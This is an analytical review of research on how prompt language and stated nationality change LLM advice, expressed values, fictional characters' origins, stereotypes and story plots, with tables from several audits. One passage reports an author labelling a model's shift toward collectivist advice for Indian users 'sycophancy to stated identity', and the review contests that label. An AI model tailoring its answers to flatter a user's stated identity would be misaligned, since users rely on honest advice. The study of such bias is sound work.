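Survey questions ask a model what it thinks is important, but users more often ask what they should do. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) replaced survey questions with ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad but ageing parents at home.

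The audit covered ten countries and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each piece of advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Their ratings correlated only moderately (0.58), and the audit averaged them.

There were four conditions:

| Condition | Prompt language | Country stated | Average score |
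|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | English | No | 4.23 |
| C2 | Local language | No | 3.94 |
| C3 | Local language | Yes ("I am from India") | 3.74 |
| C4 | English | Yes ("I am from India") | 3.71 |

Comparing C1 with C4 shows the effect of stating a country, because both prompts are in English. Comparing C1 with C2 shows the effect of language when the prompt states no country. C3 and C4 state the same country and differ only in language, so comparing them shows whether language still matters when the prompt states a country.

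On average, stating the country lowered the score by 0.52 points and changing the language lowered it by 0.29. When the prompt already stated the country, also using the local language made almost no difference, as in the survey studies.

The next table gives the results for each model. The first two numeric columns show Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Negative values mean more collectivist advice, and brackets show 95% intervals.

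| Model | Effect of country, C1 to C4 (*d*) | Effect of language, C1 to C2 (*d*) | Effect of language with country stated, C4 to C3 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.21 (−1.86 to −0.72) | −0.75 (−1.42 to −0.18) | +0.14 (p = 0.034) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.55 (−1.35 to 0.13) | −0.39 (−1.13 to 0.27) | −0.14 (p = 0.017) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.61 (−1.28 to −0.06) | −0.32 (−1.00 to 0.28) | +0.09 (p = 0.097) |

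The stated country had a larger effect than the prompt language in all three models, although Claude's interval includes zero. The intervals are wide partly because C1 has only ten answers per model. The audit used the same English prompt as the baseline for every country and ran it only once, as if for an American user.

When the prompt stated a country, using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist. With no country stated, the local language made both models' advice more collectivist. The opposite shifts were small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and both would narrowly miss statistical significance after a standard correction for testing three models. The result needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a stable difference between the two companies' models.

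The judges knew which country each user was supposed to come from, which could have influenced their ratings. The Nigerian results help check this, because Nigeria's "local language" in the audit was English. The Nigerian prompts with no country stated were therefore identical to the American ones, and the scores were almost the same (4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the US). Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the Nigerian score to 3.78. This drop came from stating the country, since neither the language nor the judges' information changed.

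Hindi was the main exception to the overall pattern, which suggests that language can have a strong effect in particular cases. Advice in Hindi with no country stated scored 3.15, nearly as low as advice in English to someone from India (3.05). For Mexico, advice scored 4.05 in Spanish with no country stated and 3.50 in English with the country stated. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found something similar with survey questions in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Models mostly gave secular and self-expressive answers, but some switched to traditional, survival-oriented ones in Hindi.

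Jeripity Venkata calls GPT-5.4's response to the stated country "sycophancy to stated identity". That seems harsh, because a user's own statement is usually better evidence of where they are from than the language they write in. But the audit did not test whether users from India want more collectivist advice.

The audit also compares the advice with the World Values Survey and reports that it was 0.76 points more individualist than people's own values, with Japan as the only exception. This comparison is unreliable. The audit uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce and question 71 for attitudes to authority, but in the survey's seventh wave, question 45 asks about greater respect for authority and question 71 about confidence in the government. Some countries' survey scores are also exactly 1 or 5, which an average could reach only if everyone gave the same answer. These errors do not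 affect the comparisons between the four conditions, which do not use the survey data.

### Chinese and English prompts

The best-known evidence that language alone changes a model's values is a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE questionnaires from cultural psychology in Chinese and English, collecting 100 answers per measure in each language. In Chinese, both models gave more weight to the group and less to the individual than they did in English, and they explained people's behaviour more by situation and less by personality.

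When the researchers also asked for advice on an insurance advertisement, GPT tended to choose a slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*. Telling the models in English to take the role of a Chinese person moved their answers in the same direction as writing in Chinese. This fits the studies that found a strong effect of the stated country, but the paper also found a consistent effect of language.

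Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to replicate the result with eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. They used 30 to 60 items in each of their four main experiments, compared with 4 to 21 in the original. None of these experiments showed an overall effect of language. A few models were sensitive to language on particular tasks, but none was consistently sensitive.

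This weakens the original claim without refuting it. Sun and Wang wrote new test items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs. They also asked the models to justify each answer, which may have changed the ratings. One of their experiments could not isolate the effect of language, because the prompts in both languages told the model to answer as an "average Chinese person". *Nature Human Behaviour* rejected their criticism on the grounds that it did not fundamentally challenge the original study.

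The effect may be stronger for political questions about China. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

Prompt language also affects the places a model chooses much more clearly than the values it expresses. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models questions such as which traditional dances exist, and told them to choose the place themselves. Depending on the model, 43 to 78% of the answers referred to a country where the prompt language is official. A model can therefore choose a Mexican setting for a Spanish prompt without giving the opinions of a typical Mexican.

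### Do survey answers predict what a model writes?

The main objection to this research is that a model's survey answers may be a poor guide to its ordinary replies. Someone asking for help with a difficult boss, for example, does not ask the model to rate obedience from 1 to 5. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which found early GPT models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, itself warned against generalising from survey questions to other uses.

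Survey answers can also change for reasons unrelated to culture. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, all now old, 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation of the differences between countries.

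Leaving out a neutral option can create a preference. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality, but when Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that, across 12 models, variation caused by the test itself was larger than the differences between models in 42% of the combinations of model and question it could analyse. Another source of noise is whether the model answers as a person or as a machine. *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports that, when asked how important leisure is, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes said that an AI does not need leisure.

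One reply is that these problems make it hard to trust a model's exact position on a map of values, but matter less when researchers ask the same question in the same format and change only the country or the language. Even then, a shift in the answers could depend on the format chosen.

Another reply is to test advice directly. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turn survey questions into dilemmas because models often answer direct questions neutrally. Jeripity Venkata's audit used requests for advice and still found that the stated country mattered more than the prompt language. In Arif and colleagues' tests of social customs, naming the country also brought free-form advice closer to local practice. These results support the survey studies' findings on the effect of a stated country, but they do not show that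 a model's survey score predicts its advice.

The values that models express are also unstable when researchers test them with tasks instead of surveys. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job application letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before rating the letters changed several preferences, and so did telling them to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

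Researchers can also ask a model what people in a country think, which tests its knowledge rather than its own opinion. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to predict how people in named societies would rate everyday behaviour. For 16 societies, using the local language as well as the society's name reduced the error modestly, by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points, so language can add some information even when the country is known. Even with local-language prompts, every model predicted smaller differences between societies than the survey found.

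There is little evidence from ordinary use. The audit's dilemmas are closer to real requests than a questionnaire is, but one researcher wrote all ten, and users rarely state their country in a separate sentence. None of these studies compared a model's survey answers with its replies to real users from the same countries, which would be a direct test.

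## Where do fictional characters come from in each prompt language?

Characters mostly come from the part of the world where people speak the prompt language. In the largest test so far, 84% of characters in Hindi stories came from South Asia and 78% of those in Ukrainian stories came from Europe. English was an exception. More characters in English stories came from Latin America than from North America, and only 4% came from Europe, which includes Britain and Ireland. Some stereotypes also changed with the prompt language, although the evidence is weaker.

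These figures come from *StereoTales*, the May 2026 audit in which 23 models generated roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Newer versions have since replaced the GPT, Claude and Gemini models listed here.

### From prompt to stereotype

Each prompt gives one fact about the main character and one situation. The 79 possible facts, such as "immigrant", "low income" or "Muslim", cover 19 attributes. The 36 situations include having a family dinner, playing chess, applying for food stamps and robbing a grocery store. Combining every fact with every situation gives 2,844 prompts, which native speakers translated into each language. Each model wrote one story of about 200 words per prompt.

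The prompt also asks for a story that reveals the character's background, and suggests details such as ethnicity, geographic origin and immigration status. Someone who just asks for a story about a person at a concert might get a different kind of character.

Three small models then read each story and recorded all 19 attributes of the main character. Le Jeune and colleagues kept the majority answer and marked an attribute as unknown if the models disagreed or the story contained no clear evidence. They checked the results by hand on 30 English and French stories. The models contradicted the human reader in about 5% of cases overall and in 13% of cases for immigration status. The published results of this check include no figure for geographic origin.

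The next step was to count how often each fact in the prompt occurred together with each trait in the story. The result is a contingency table. Here is an invented example for one model, with 360 stories per income level (36 situations in ten languages):

| Income given in the prompt | Basic education in the story | More education in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 | 180 |
| Middle | 27 | 333 |
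| High | 9 | 351 |

Two tests apply to the table as a whole. Fisher's exact test estimates how likely such an uneven table would be if income and education were unrelated. Cramér's *V* measures the strength of the link from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect):

*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × *d*))

Here χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected without a link, *n* is the number of stories, and *d* is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. A table passes if *V* is at least 0.3/√*d*. In the example *d* is 1 and *V* is 0.53, so it passes. (The study also applies a small correction to *V*, which makes no real difference here.)

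Each pair of values must then be individually significant and have a lift of at least 2. Half of the low-income characters in the example have a basic education, compared with 20% of all characters in the table, so the lift is 2.5. In the real data, this pair met both conditions in all 23 models, with a lift of 2.6 according to the results Le Jeune and colleagues published online.

Finally, 247 people in the UK rated the associations, about eight per association. They saw a plain description of the pattern instead of the stories, and said on a five-point scale whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4.

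With all languages pooled, this process found 784 associations, of which 118 were harmful. For example, nine models tended to give Jewish characters jobs in business, finance or law. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

The lift threshold misses many stereotypes about immigrants. A group that makes up half of a table can never have a lift above 2, because its share can at most double, from half to all. Immigration status has only two values, "immigrant" and "citizen", with equal numbers of prompts, so an association with "immigrant" in the prompt can barely reach the threshold. Only one of the 118 harmful associations is of this kind. The study's comparisons between languages, described below, do not use the threshold.

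### Character origins in ten languages

The table shows the origins of the main characters as percentages, with all 23 models combined. It leaves out characters of unknown origin. "Latin America" includes Mexico and the Caribbean, and the last column combines South-East Asia, Central Asia and Oceania.

| Prompt language | Latin America | North America | Europe | North Africa | Middle East | Sub-Saharan Africa | South Asia | East Asia | Other |
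|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | **37.4** | 33.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
| Spanish | **66.7** | 7.6 | 9.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Portuguese | **79.5** | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| French | 11.5 | 8.5 | **31.1** | 24.1 | 3.9 | 10.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Italian | 11.0 | 3.9 | **59.1** | 9.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
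| Dutch | 12.6 | 2.7 | **46.6** | 14.8 | 9.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Ukrainian | 4.4 | 3.0 | **77.7** | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Arabic | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.1 | 24.9 | **47.5** | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| Hindi | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | **83.6** | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Chinese | 14.1 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | **46.9** | 7.7 |

Le Jeune and colleagues call this pattern geographic anchoring. It is strongest in Hindi, Portuguese and Ukrainian. Arabic looks more divided than it is because the study counts Egypt and Sudan as North Africa. In Arabic, 72% of the characters come from North Africa or the Middle East.

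A character may come from a different place than where the story is set. The models that read the stories had to match any country or region mentioned to one on the list, so a woman born in Algeria who lives in Lyon would probably count as North African. This matters most for French, where more than a third of the characters come from Africa. Some may live in Algiers or Dakar and others in Paris, but the table doesn't show how many live in each place. In Dutch, the 15% from North Africa are more likely to be migrants or their children.

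When the prompt is in Portuguese, 2.7% of the characters come from Europe, so characters from Portugal must be rare. In seven of the ten languages, more than 10% of the characters come from Latin America. These include Chinese, where the share is hard to explain by geography or migration.

### Why are there so many Latin Americans in English stories?

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained their models to represent Americans of Latin American origin more often. They did not test this idea.

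The prompts are another possible cause. All of them mention immigration status and ask for details of the character's social and economic background, and several of the situations involve poverty or crime. The term "food stamps" also places a story in the United States. A model that has to convey all this in 200 words might well make the character an immigrant from Mexico or Guatemala.

Too few prompts specify "immigrant" or "low income" to explain the result. Each term appears in 36 of the 2,844 prompts, or 1.3%. Even if all the characters generated from these prompts were Latin American, they would account for only about 3 of the 37 percentage points.

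Limited evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond these prompts. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on research by Samsung and the University of Warsaw into invented people who recur in AI-generated documents. "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen" appear as volcano experts, astronauts, podcast hosts and academic authors. Vasquez is a Spanish surname, and these roles don't suggest hardship. But a surname indicates only possible ancestry, and two names are little evidence of how common Latin American characters are overall.

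First names also differ between languages, but they don't closely follow real people's names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compared the most common names in fiction by 19 models with official name records for English, Spanish, French and German. French was the only language in which the five most common names in the stories overlapped with the five most common in the records. The shared name, Léo, belonged to 16.6% of named characters but 0.7% of babies. The Spanish comparison uses records from Spain, so some of the difference there may come from Latin American characters.

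### Stories with an imposed origin

The table of origins is based on prompts that each impose one fact on the story, so it does not show which origins a model would choose without one. In 396 of the 2,844 prompts (14%), the imposed fact is the character's geographic origin, which takes one of 11 values.

The table seems to include these stories, since almost no region falls below 1.2% in any language, not even Oceania in Ukrainian. The paper does not say that the table leaves them out. Each region is imposed in 1.3% of prompts, and this share rises slightly once characters of unknown origin are excluded. That would produce the minimum of 1.1 to 1.5% in every row.

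If so, the table understates geographic anchoring. To get a rough estimate for the stories in which the model chose the origin, we can subtract each language's smallest regional share from all 11 regions and rescale the rest. South Asia's share in Hindi then rises from 84% to about 94%, and Latin America's rises from 80% to 91% in Portuguese and from 67% to 78% in Spanish. In English, Latin America rises to 43% and North America to 38%.

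Characters from Oceania make up 1.5% of all characters in English, which is the minimum. The models therefore seem to have written about Australians and New Zealanders almost only when told to.

Other facts that the prompts impose also affect the remaining stories. For example, all 23 models linked Buddhist characters with South-East Asia, so the prompts that specify a Buddhist raise that region's share in every language. To find the models' true default, a researcher would have to repeat the test with prompts that give only a situation.

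### Which stereotypes depend on the language?

To compare languages, Le Jeune and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each one. They dropped the lift threshold because lift depends on how common a group is, which varies by language. They still required an association to be statistically significant, to come from a table with at least a medium effect, and to appear in at least two models.

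About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Harmless associations, such as the link between old age and retirement, tended to appear in more languages. The number of harmful associations in a language was not clearly related to the amount of web text in that language.

Languages from the same region shared more of their harmful associations. The study measured this overlap by dividing the number of associations found in both languages by the number found in either. French, Italian and Dutch formed the clearest group, which reappeared in 81% of 1,000 random resamples of the data. Dutch is not a Romance language, so shared grammar or vocabulary cannot explain the group. Spanish and Portuguese formed a weaker pair, which reappeared in 41% of the resamples.

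Counting the languages in which a link is significant probably exaggerates how local the stereotypes are. Each model wrote only 36 stories per imposed value in each language, so a moderate link could easily be significant in two languages and just miss significance in the other eight.

In its best-known example, the paper reports that English stories stood out for portraying Latin American immigrants as less educated. But in the list that Le Jeune and colleagues published online, the link between Latin American origin and basic education appears in all ten languages. The languages differ in how many models produce a stereotype, not in whether it appears.

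### Tests on majority and minority groups

Le Jeune and colleagues predicted that prompting in a language would reduce harmful associations about the majority group among its speakers and increase those about minorities. For each language, they listed an unmarked region and religion and some protected groups. For French, the unmarked identities were European and Christian, and the protected groups were North Africans, sub-Saharan Africans, Muslims, Jews and atheists. They finalized the lists after looking at the table of origins but before running the tests.

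For each model, the measure is

Δ = *h*(language) − average *h*(comparison languages)

where *h* is the number of harmful associations that involve the group. The comparison leaves out other languages in which the group has the same status. Suppose a model produces four harmful associations about Latin Americans in English and an average of one in the other nine languages. Then Δ is +3.

Of the 26 tests on protected groups with enough data, seven found a significant increase, four found a significant decrease and 15 found no clear difference. These are the seven increases:

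| Prompt language | Protected group | Median Δ per model | Group's share of characters in this language | Median share in the other nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin Americans | +2.56 | 37.4% | 11.5% |
| English | South Asians | +0.79 | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| French | Sub-Saharan Africans | +1.67 | 10.1% | 2.7% |
| French | Jews | +0.57 | – | – |
| Italian | Sub-Saharan Africans | +1.67 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
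| Dutch | Middle Easterners | +0.75 | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| Chinese | South-East Asians | +0.88 | 4.7% | 1.9% |

The last two columns, which use the table of origins, suggest a partial explanation. In all six cases that involve a region, people from that region were also more common in that language than in most others. A significance test can more easily detect a group's links with poverty or low education when the group appears more often. Some of the increase may therefore reflect how often the models wrote about these groups, not only how they portrayed them.

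Harmful associations about Muslims did not increase significantly in any of the eight languages whose lists of protected groups include Muslims, and they decreased in Spanish. This test was weak because only Portuguese and Arabic were left for comparison. The associations were especially widespread in Portuguese, where 19 models produced them, compared with five in Spanish. The researchers acknowledge that leaving Muslims off the Portuguese list may have been an oversight, but they kept the list because changing it after seeing the results would have defeated the purpose of setting it in advance.

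The prediction about majority groups was somewhat more accurate with Christians excluded. Harmful associations decreased for South Asians and Hindus in Hindi, Latin Americans in Portuguese and non-religious people in Chinese. There was no clear difference for Latin Americans in Spanish or for Middle Easterners and Muslims in Arabic.

Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models act as "cultural chameleons" that adopt the biases of the prompt language. Some results fit this description, but most of the tests on minorities do not.

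### "Christian" characters in English stories

Christianity was the majority religion for seven of the languages, so the study predicted fewer harmful associations about Christians in those languages than in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. It found more in all seven, with the median model producing one extra harmful association in English and 2.3 in Portuguese.

The harmful associations had little to do with religion. They linked Christian characters only with basic education, illiteracy, citizenship and sub-Saharan African origin, so Le Jeune and colleagues looked at which people the models portrayed when they wrote about Christians.

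They used a pool of 26,712 English stories from all 23 models. The Christian characters had these traits:

| Trait | Share of Christian characters in English |
|---|---|
| Low income | 78% |
| Renting a home | 74% |
| Precarious job or unemployed | 52% |
| Immigrant | 48% |
| From Latin America | 46% |
| Trades or manual labour | 42% |
| Basic education | 35% |
| From North America | 30% |
| Native-born or naturalised citizen | 28% |

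The typical Christian in the English stories was thus a poor worker, often an immigrant from Latin America. According to the researchers, the English stereotypes about Christians are really stereotypes about this group. In French, the Christian characters were often foreign or sub-Saharan African. In Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, they were mostly locals, and fewer than 5% were immigrants. The word "Christian" therefore leads to different characters in each language, along with the stereotypes about them.

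This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the paper has no matching figures for all English characters. At least 37% of all English characters with a known origin were Latin American, so Christians may differ only modestly from the rest. If most of the other characters were also poor, the 78% figure would be weak evidence of anything specific to Christians.

Christian characters may also seem poorly educated because of how the contingency table is designed. It compares characters labelled Christian in the prompt with those labelled Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or atheist. If models tend to give Jewish and atheist characters university degrees, Christians will seem poorly educated by comparison, even if their education is average for the stories as a whole.

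In the online results from Le Jeune and colleagues, "Christian" is associated with basic education in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese as well as the seven majority-Christian languages. The stereotype must therefore apply, at least in part, to local Christian characters in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

### The limits of a British rating panel

Every count of harmful associations depends on what the UK panel considered harmful. Many of the stereotypes concern African and Asian people, but about 90% of the panel's members were White. Based on the published percentages, about ten members were Black and about eight were Asian.

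Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately used only British raters. They argue that raters from different cultures would disagree so much that their average rating would mean little, while raters from one country at least apply a consistent standard. They accept that British raters will miss some stereotypes that are offensive elsewhere, and describe their counts as lower bounds. Other researchers could use the released data to try a separate panel for each language, which would also avoid mixing standards.

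The panel rated each association once and the rating applied in every language, so the same association could not be rated as more harmful in French than in Hindi. But the panel could have missed stereotypes that only Indian readers would recognise, which weakens the finding that stories in Hindi contained fewer harmful associations about South Asians and Hindus. The list of attributes has a similar gap because it omits caste.

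Each association received only about eight ratings, so one person's answer could also decide whether it counted as harmful. The panel ranked the association between city dwellers and having no children as the fifth most harmful, above the one between Christians and basic education.

The 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the British panel's. Models from American, European and Chinese companies differed from the panel in much the same way, rating stereotypes about income, education and immigration as less harmful, so their ratings do not provide an independent view from other cultures.

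## What changes in a story when the prompt names a nationality or a place?

Naming a nationality changes the names, landscape, food and symbols in a story, but usually changes the plot much less. When researchers asked one OpenAI model for stories from 236 countries and territories, it repeatedly wrote about a hero who saves a small community by reviving its traditions. Tests on other models also found that stories with different national details shared a lot of wording, but these tests measured wording better than plot. The national details are often wrong. Indian readers found an average of five problems in each story set in a place they knew well. Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, which newer models have replaced.

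### A plot that recurs across countries

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) gave OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", then replaced "Norwegian" with the equivalent word for each of 235 other countries and territories. They collected 50 stories per country, 11,800 in all, and another 50 with no nationality in the prompt.

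The prompt included the word "potential" because the model had often summarised existing novels without it. In later tests, leaving it out usually produced stories in the country's own language. Even with the word, most of the French, German and Indonesian stories were in those languages, while all the Norwegian ones were in English. Naming a nationality in an English prompt can therefore change the language of the answer.

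In a typical American story, a woman returns to her small home town after several stressful years in a big city. An old friend or neighbour tells her that people are leaving, that the town has lost touch with its history, or that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay.

A Ghanaian story has the same outline. The young people of a village care more about smartphones and the city than about their traditions, so the hero organises a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Some of the Indian heroes leave their village to get an education, but many come back. The whole collection has almost no romance, and its most common word is "heart".

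### The United States, Norway, Palestine and Israel

Rettberg and Wigers read the stories from four countries closely:

| Nationality in the prompt | Main symbol | Usual threat | Usual ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Trains and small-town stations | Loss of community, drought or a developer | A community event revives the town |
| Norwegian | Forests, fjords and guardian spirits | An imbalance between people and nature | The heroine organises the village or comes to terms with herself |
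| Palestinian | Olive trees | Soldiers or the loss of land | The community stands together, but the conflict often continues |
| Israeli | Olive trees | Local hostility, vandals or a developer | Friendship between neighbours wins people over |

The Norwegian stories follow the American outline but add a supernatural episode. A heroine, usually called Freya, Astrid, Ingrid or Elin, walks into the forest and meets a spirit who warns her of the danger to her village. The American stories have no supernatural content. The titles are also repetitive, with 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories called "The Whispering Pines" and 23 of the American titles beginning with "The Last Train".

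Some of these symbols are not very Norwegian. Freya is a rare name in Norway today, and deep pine forests don't usually grow beside fjords. "Whispering pines" is also the most frequent noun phrase in the stories for Andorra, so the model reuses some of the same details for different countries. Norway's best-known folktales have almost the opposite plot to the model's stories. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home to seek his fortune, wins a princess and half a kingdom by cunning, and never thinks of going back.

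The Palestinian stories depart furthest from the common plot. In one, Israeli soldiers attack a group of young men near an olive grove. The villagers respond with peaceful marches, tree planting and a festival, but the soldiers return and the story ends without a resolution. War stays in the background of the Israeli stories. In most of them, the hero has one Jewish and one Arab parent or befriends an Arab neighbour, and the opponents are masked vandals or a hotel developer instead of an army or an armed group.

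These differences affect names and scenery, but also who the opponent is and whether the conflict ends. The festival and the emphasis on heritage remain.

### What one model and one prompt can show

Rettberg and Wigers say the stories overwhelmingly share one plot, but they did not count how many do. They read all the stories for the four countries, sampled many others, and found that the content began to repeat after about ten stories per country. This is good evidence that stories within a country are alike, but it is weaker evidence about the 200 or more countries whose stories they only sampled or analysed by word counts.

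The prompt may also lead models toward this plot. A "Norwegian story" could mean any story set in Norway or one typical of the nation, and heritage is an obvious theme for a story of the second kind. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity.

The 50 stories whose prompts named no nationality could help answer this, but the paper does not describe their content. If they also feature a return to a small town, the plot is probably the model's default. If they don't, naming a nationality may introduce the theme of tradition. The stories are public, so other researchers could check.

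It is also unclear whether the plot is specifically American. Rettberg and Wigers compare it with Hallmark Channel television films, citing a *New York Times* analysis that found a heroine returning to her home town in 40% of 424 such films. The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't establish where the model learned the plot. They tested only one small American model, mostly in English, so it remains unclear from their study whether Chinese models or prompts in other languages produce the same stories.

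### Removing the national words

Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*. They asked five models for children's stories in English on 125 topics, such as honesty or corruption, "for" a child of each of 193 nationalities. Each model wrote five stories per prompt, or 120,625 in total.

Researchers have asked whether models change the whole story when a prompt names a nationality, or only insert local words into a common template. With a template, an American boy might stop for coffee after baseball practice and an Indian boy for tea after cricket, but both would then return the extra change a shopkeeper gave them.

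First, they ranked the words most closely tied to each nationality. The score for a word *w* and a nationality *c* was

NPMI(*w*, *c*) = log[P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) × P(*c*))] / −log P(*w*, *c*)

The fraction inside the square brackets is the lift. If "fjord" appeared only in stories for Norwegian children, its lift would be 193, because one in 193 stories is written for them. Dividing by −log P(*w*, *c*) reduces the scores of very rare words.

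Next, they trained a program to recognise the nationality from the complete stories. On stories by GPT-4o mini, the model in Rettberg and Wigers's study, the program scored 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.005 for guessing. They then hid each nationality's highest-ranked words until the program did no better than guessing.

Finally, they measured what share of all the four-word sequences in two stories on the same topic appeared in both. The last two columns of the table show this overlap for stories about different nationalities as a percentage of the overlap for stories about the same nationality. At 100%, stories about different nationalities would be as similar as stories about the same one.

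| Model | Share of vocabulary hidden to reach chance | Relative overlap, original stories | Relative overlap, words hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 85% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 64% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 61% | 71% |

Even with no words hidden, stories for different nationalities shared 61 to 85% as many phrases as stories for the same nationality. Hiding the national words increased the similarity more than hiding the same number of random words did. Some phrases appeared for almost every nationality. All 193 had stories with the words "there lived a young boy named", followed by Timmy, Liwei, Julien or Arjun.

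This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond one model, but it doesn't show that the stories share a plot. The overlap is small in absolute terms. For GPT-4o mini, two stories for different nationalities shared only 1.6% of their four-word sequences, or 2.1% with the national words hidden. Stories can also tell the same plot in different words, or open with the same stock phrase and then diverge.

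The figures of 9 to 17% are shares of the vocabulary of all the stories together, so they don't show how much of each story had to be removed. If the stories contained 50,000 different words, 11% would be 5,500 words per nationality, far more than a short story contains. The program had also learned from complete stories, in which names and places reveal the nationality, so learning subtler signs would have helped it little. Stories for the same nationality were still more alike than others after the national words were removed, so some signs of nationality did remain.

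Bhatt and colleagues also checked the national words against a list of known stereotypes. They report that the stereotypes were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia. These averages may come from very few words. The ten highest scores for GPT-4o mini are all multiples of one third, as they would be if three people had rated a single word.

*Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026), a smaller follow-up, tested whether models can distinguish storytelling traditions within one country. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 pieces in the manner of the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, classical Tamil poetry or Bengali folk tales. A program converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with 1 as the highest similarity. On average, each model's pieces were closer to authentic texts from the tradition they imitated (0.55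 to 0.66) than to texts from the other two (0.41 to 0.56).

The models thus did more than write one generic Indian story. But their pieces for different traditions still resembled each other, with similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.66, which Rathore interprets as partial homogenisation. The paper doesn't report how similar the authentic texts from different traditions are to one another, so there is no baseline for judging that interpretation. Prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced pieces less similar to the authentic texts than English prompts did. This result may reflect the method, because the authentic texts were English translations and the comparison program works best in English.

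### Nationality and prompt language in children's stories

Stories about different nationalities can have different themes even when their plots are similar. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that English stories for non-Western children emphasized heritage, tradition and family more than stories for Western children did. Rettberg and Wigers found nostalgia for tradition in the American stories as well, so the contrast may depend on what the prompt asks for.

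*BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the multilingual successor to that study, varied nationality and language separately. It combined 27 nationalities with six religious affiliations (including atheism), two social classes, three words for the parent and three for the child. This made 2,916 prompts, each in eight languages. In one prompt, a working-class Muslim mother from Egypt asks for a bedtime story for her six-year-old boy. Three small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, each answered every prompt five times in each language, producing 349,920 stories.

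Another model listed the adjectives for the main character, the setting and any cultural references. Human checkers found at least partial support in the story for 86% of the traits they examined.

The clearest effects of prompt language concern gender:

- In both 8B models, words about caring and relationships were more common in stories for girls in all the languages analysed.
- Qwen linked boys with intelligence, especially in Arabic and Russian.
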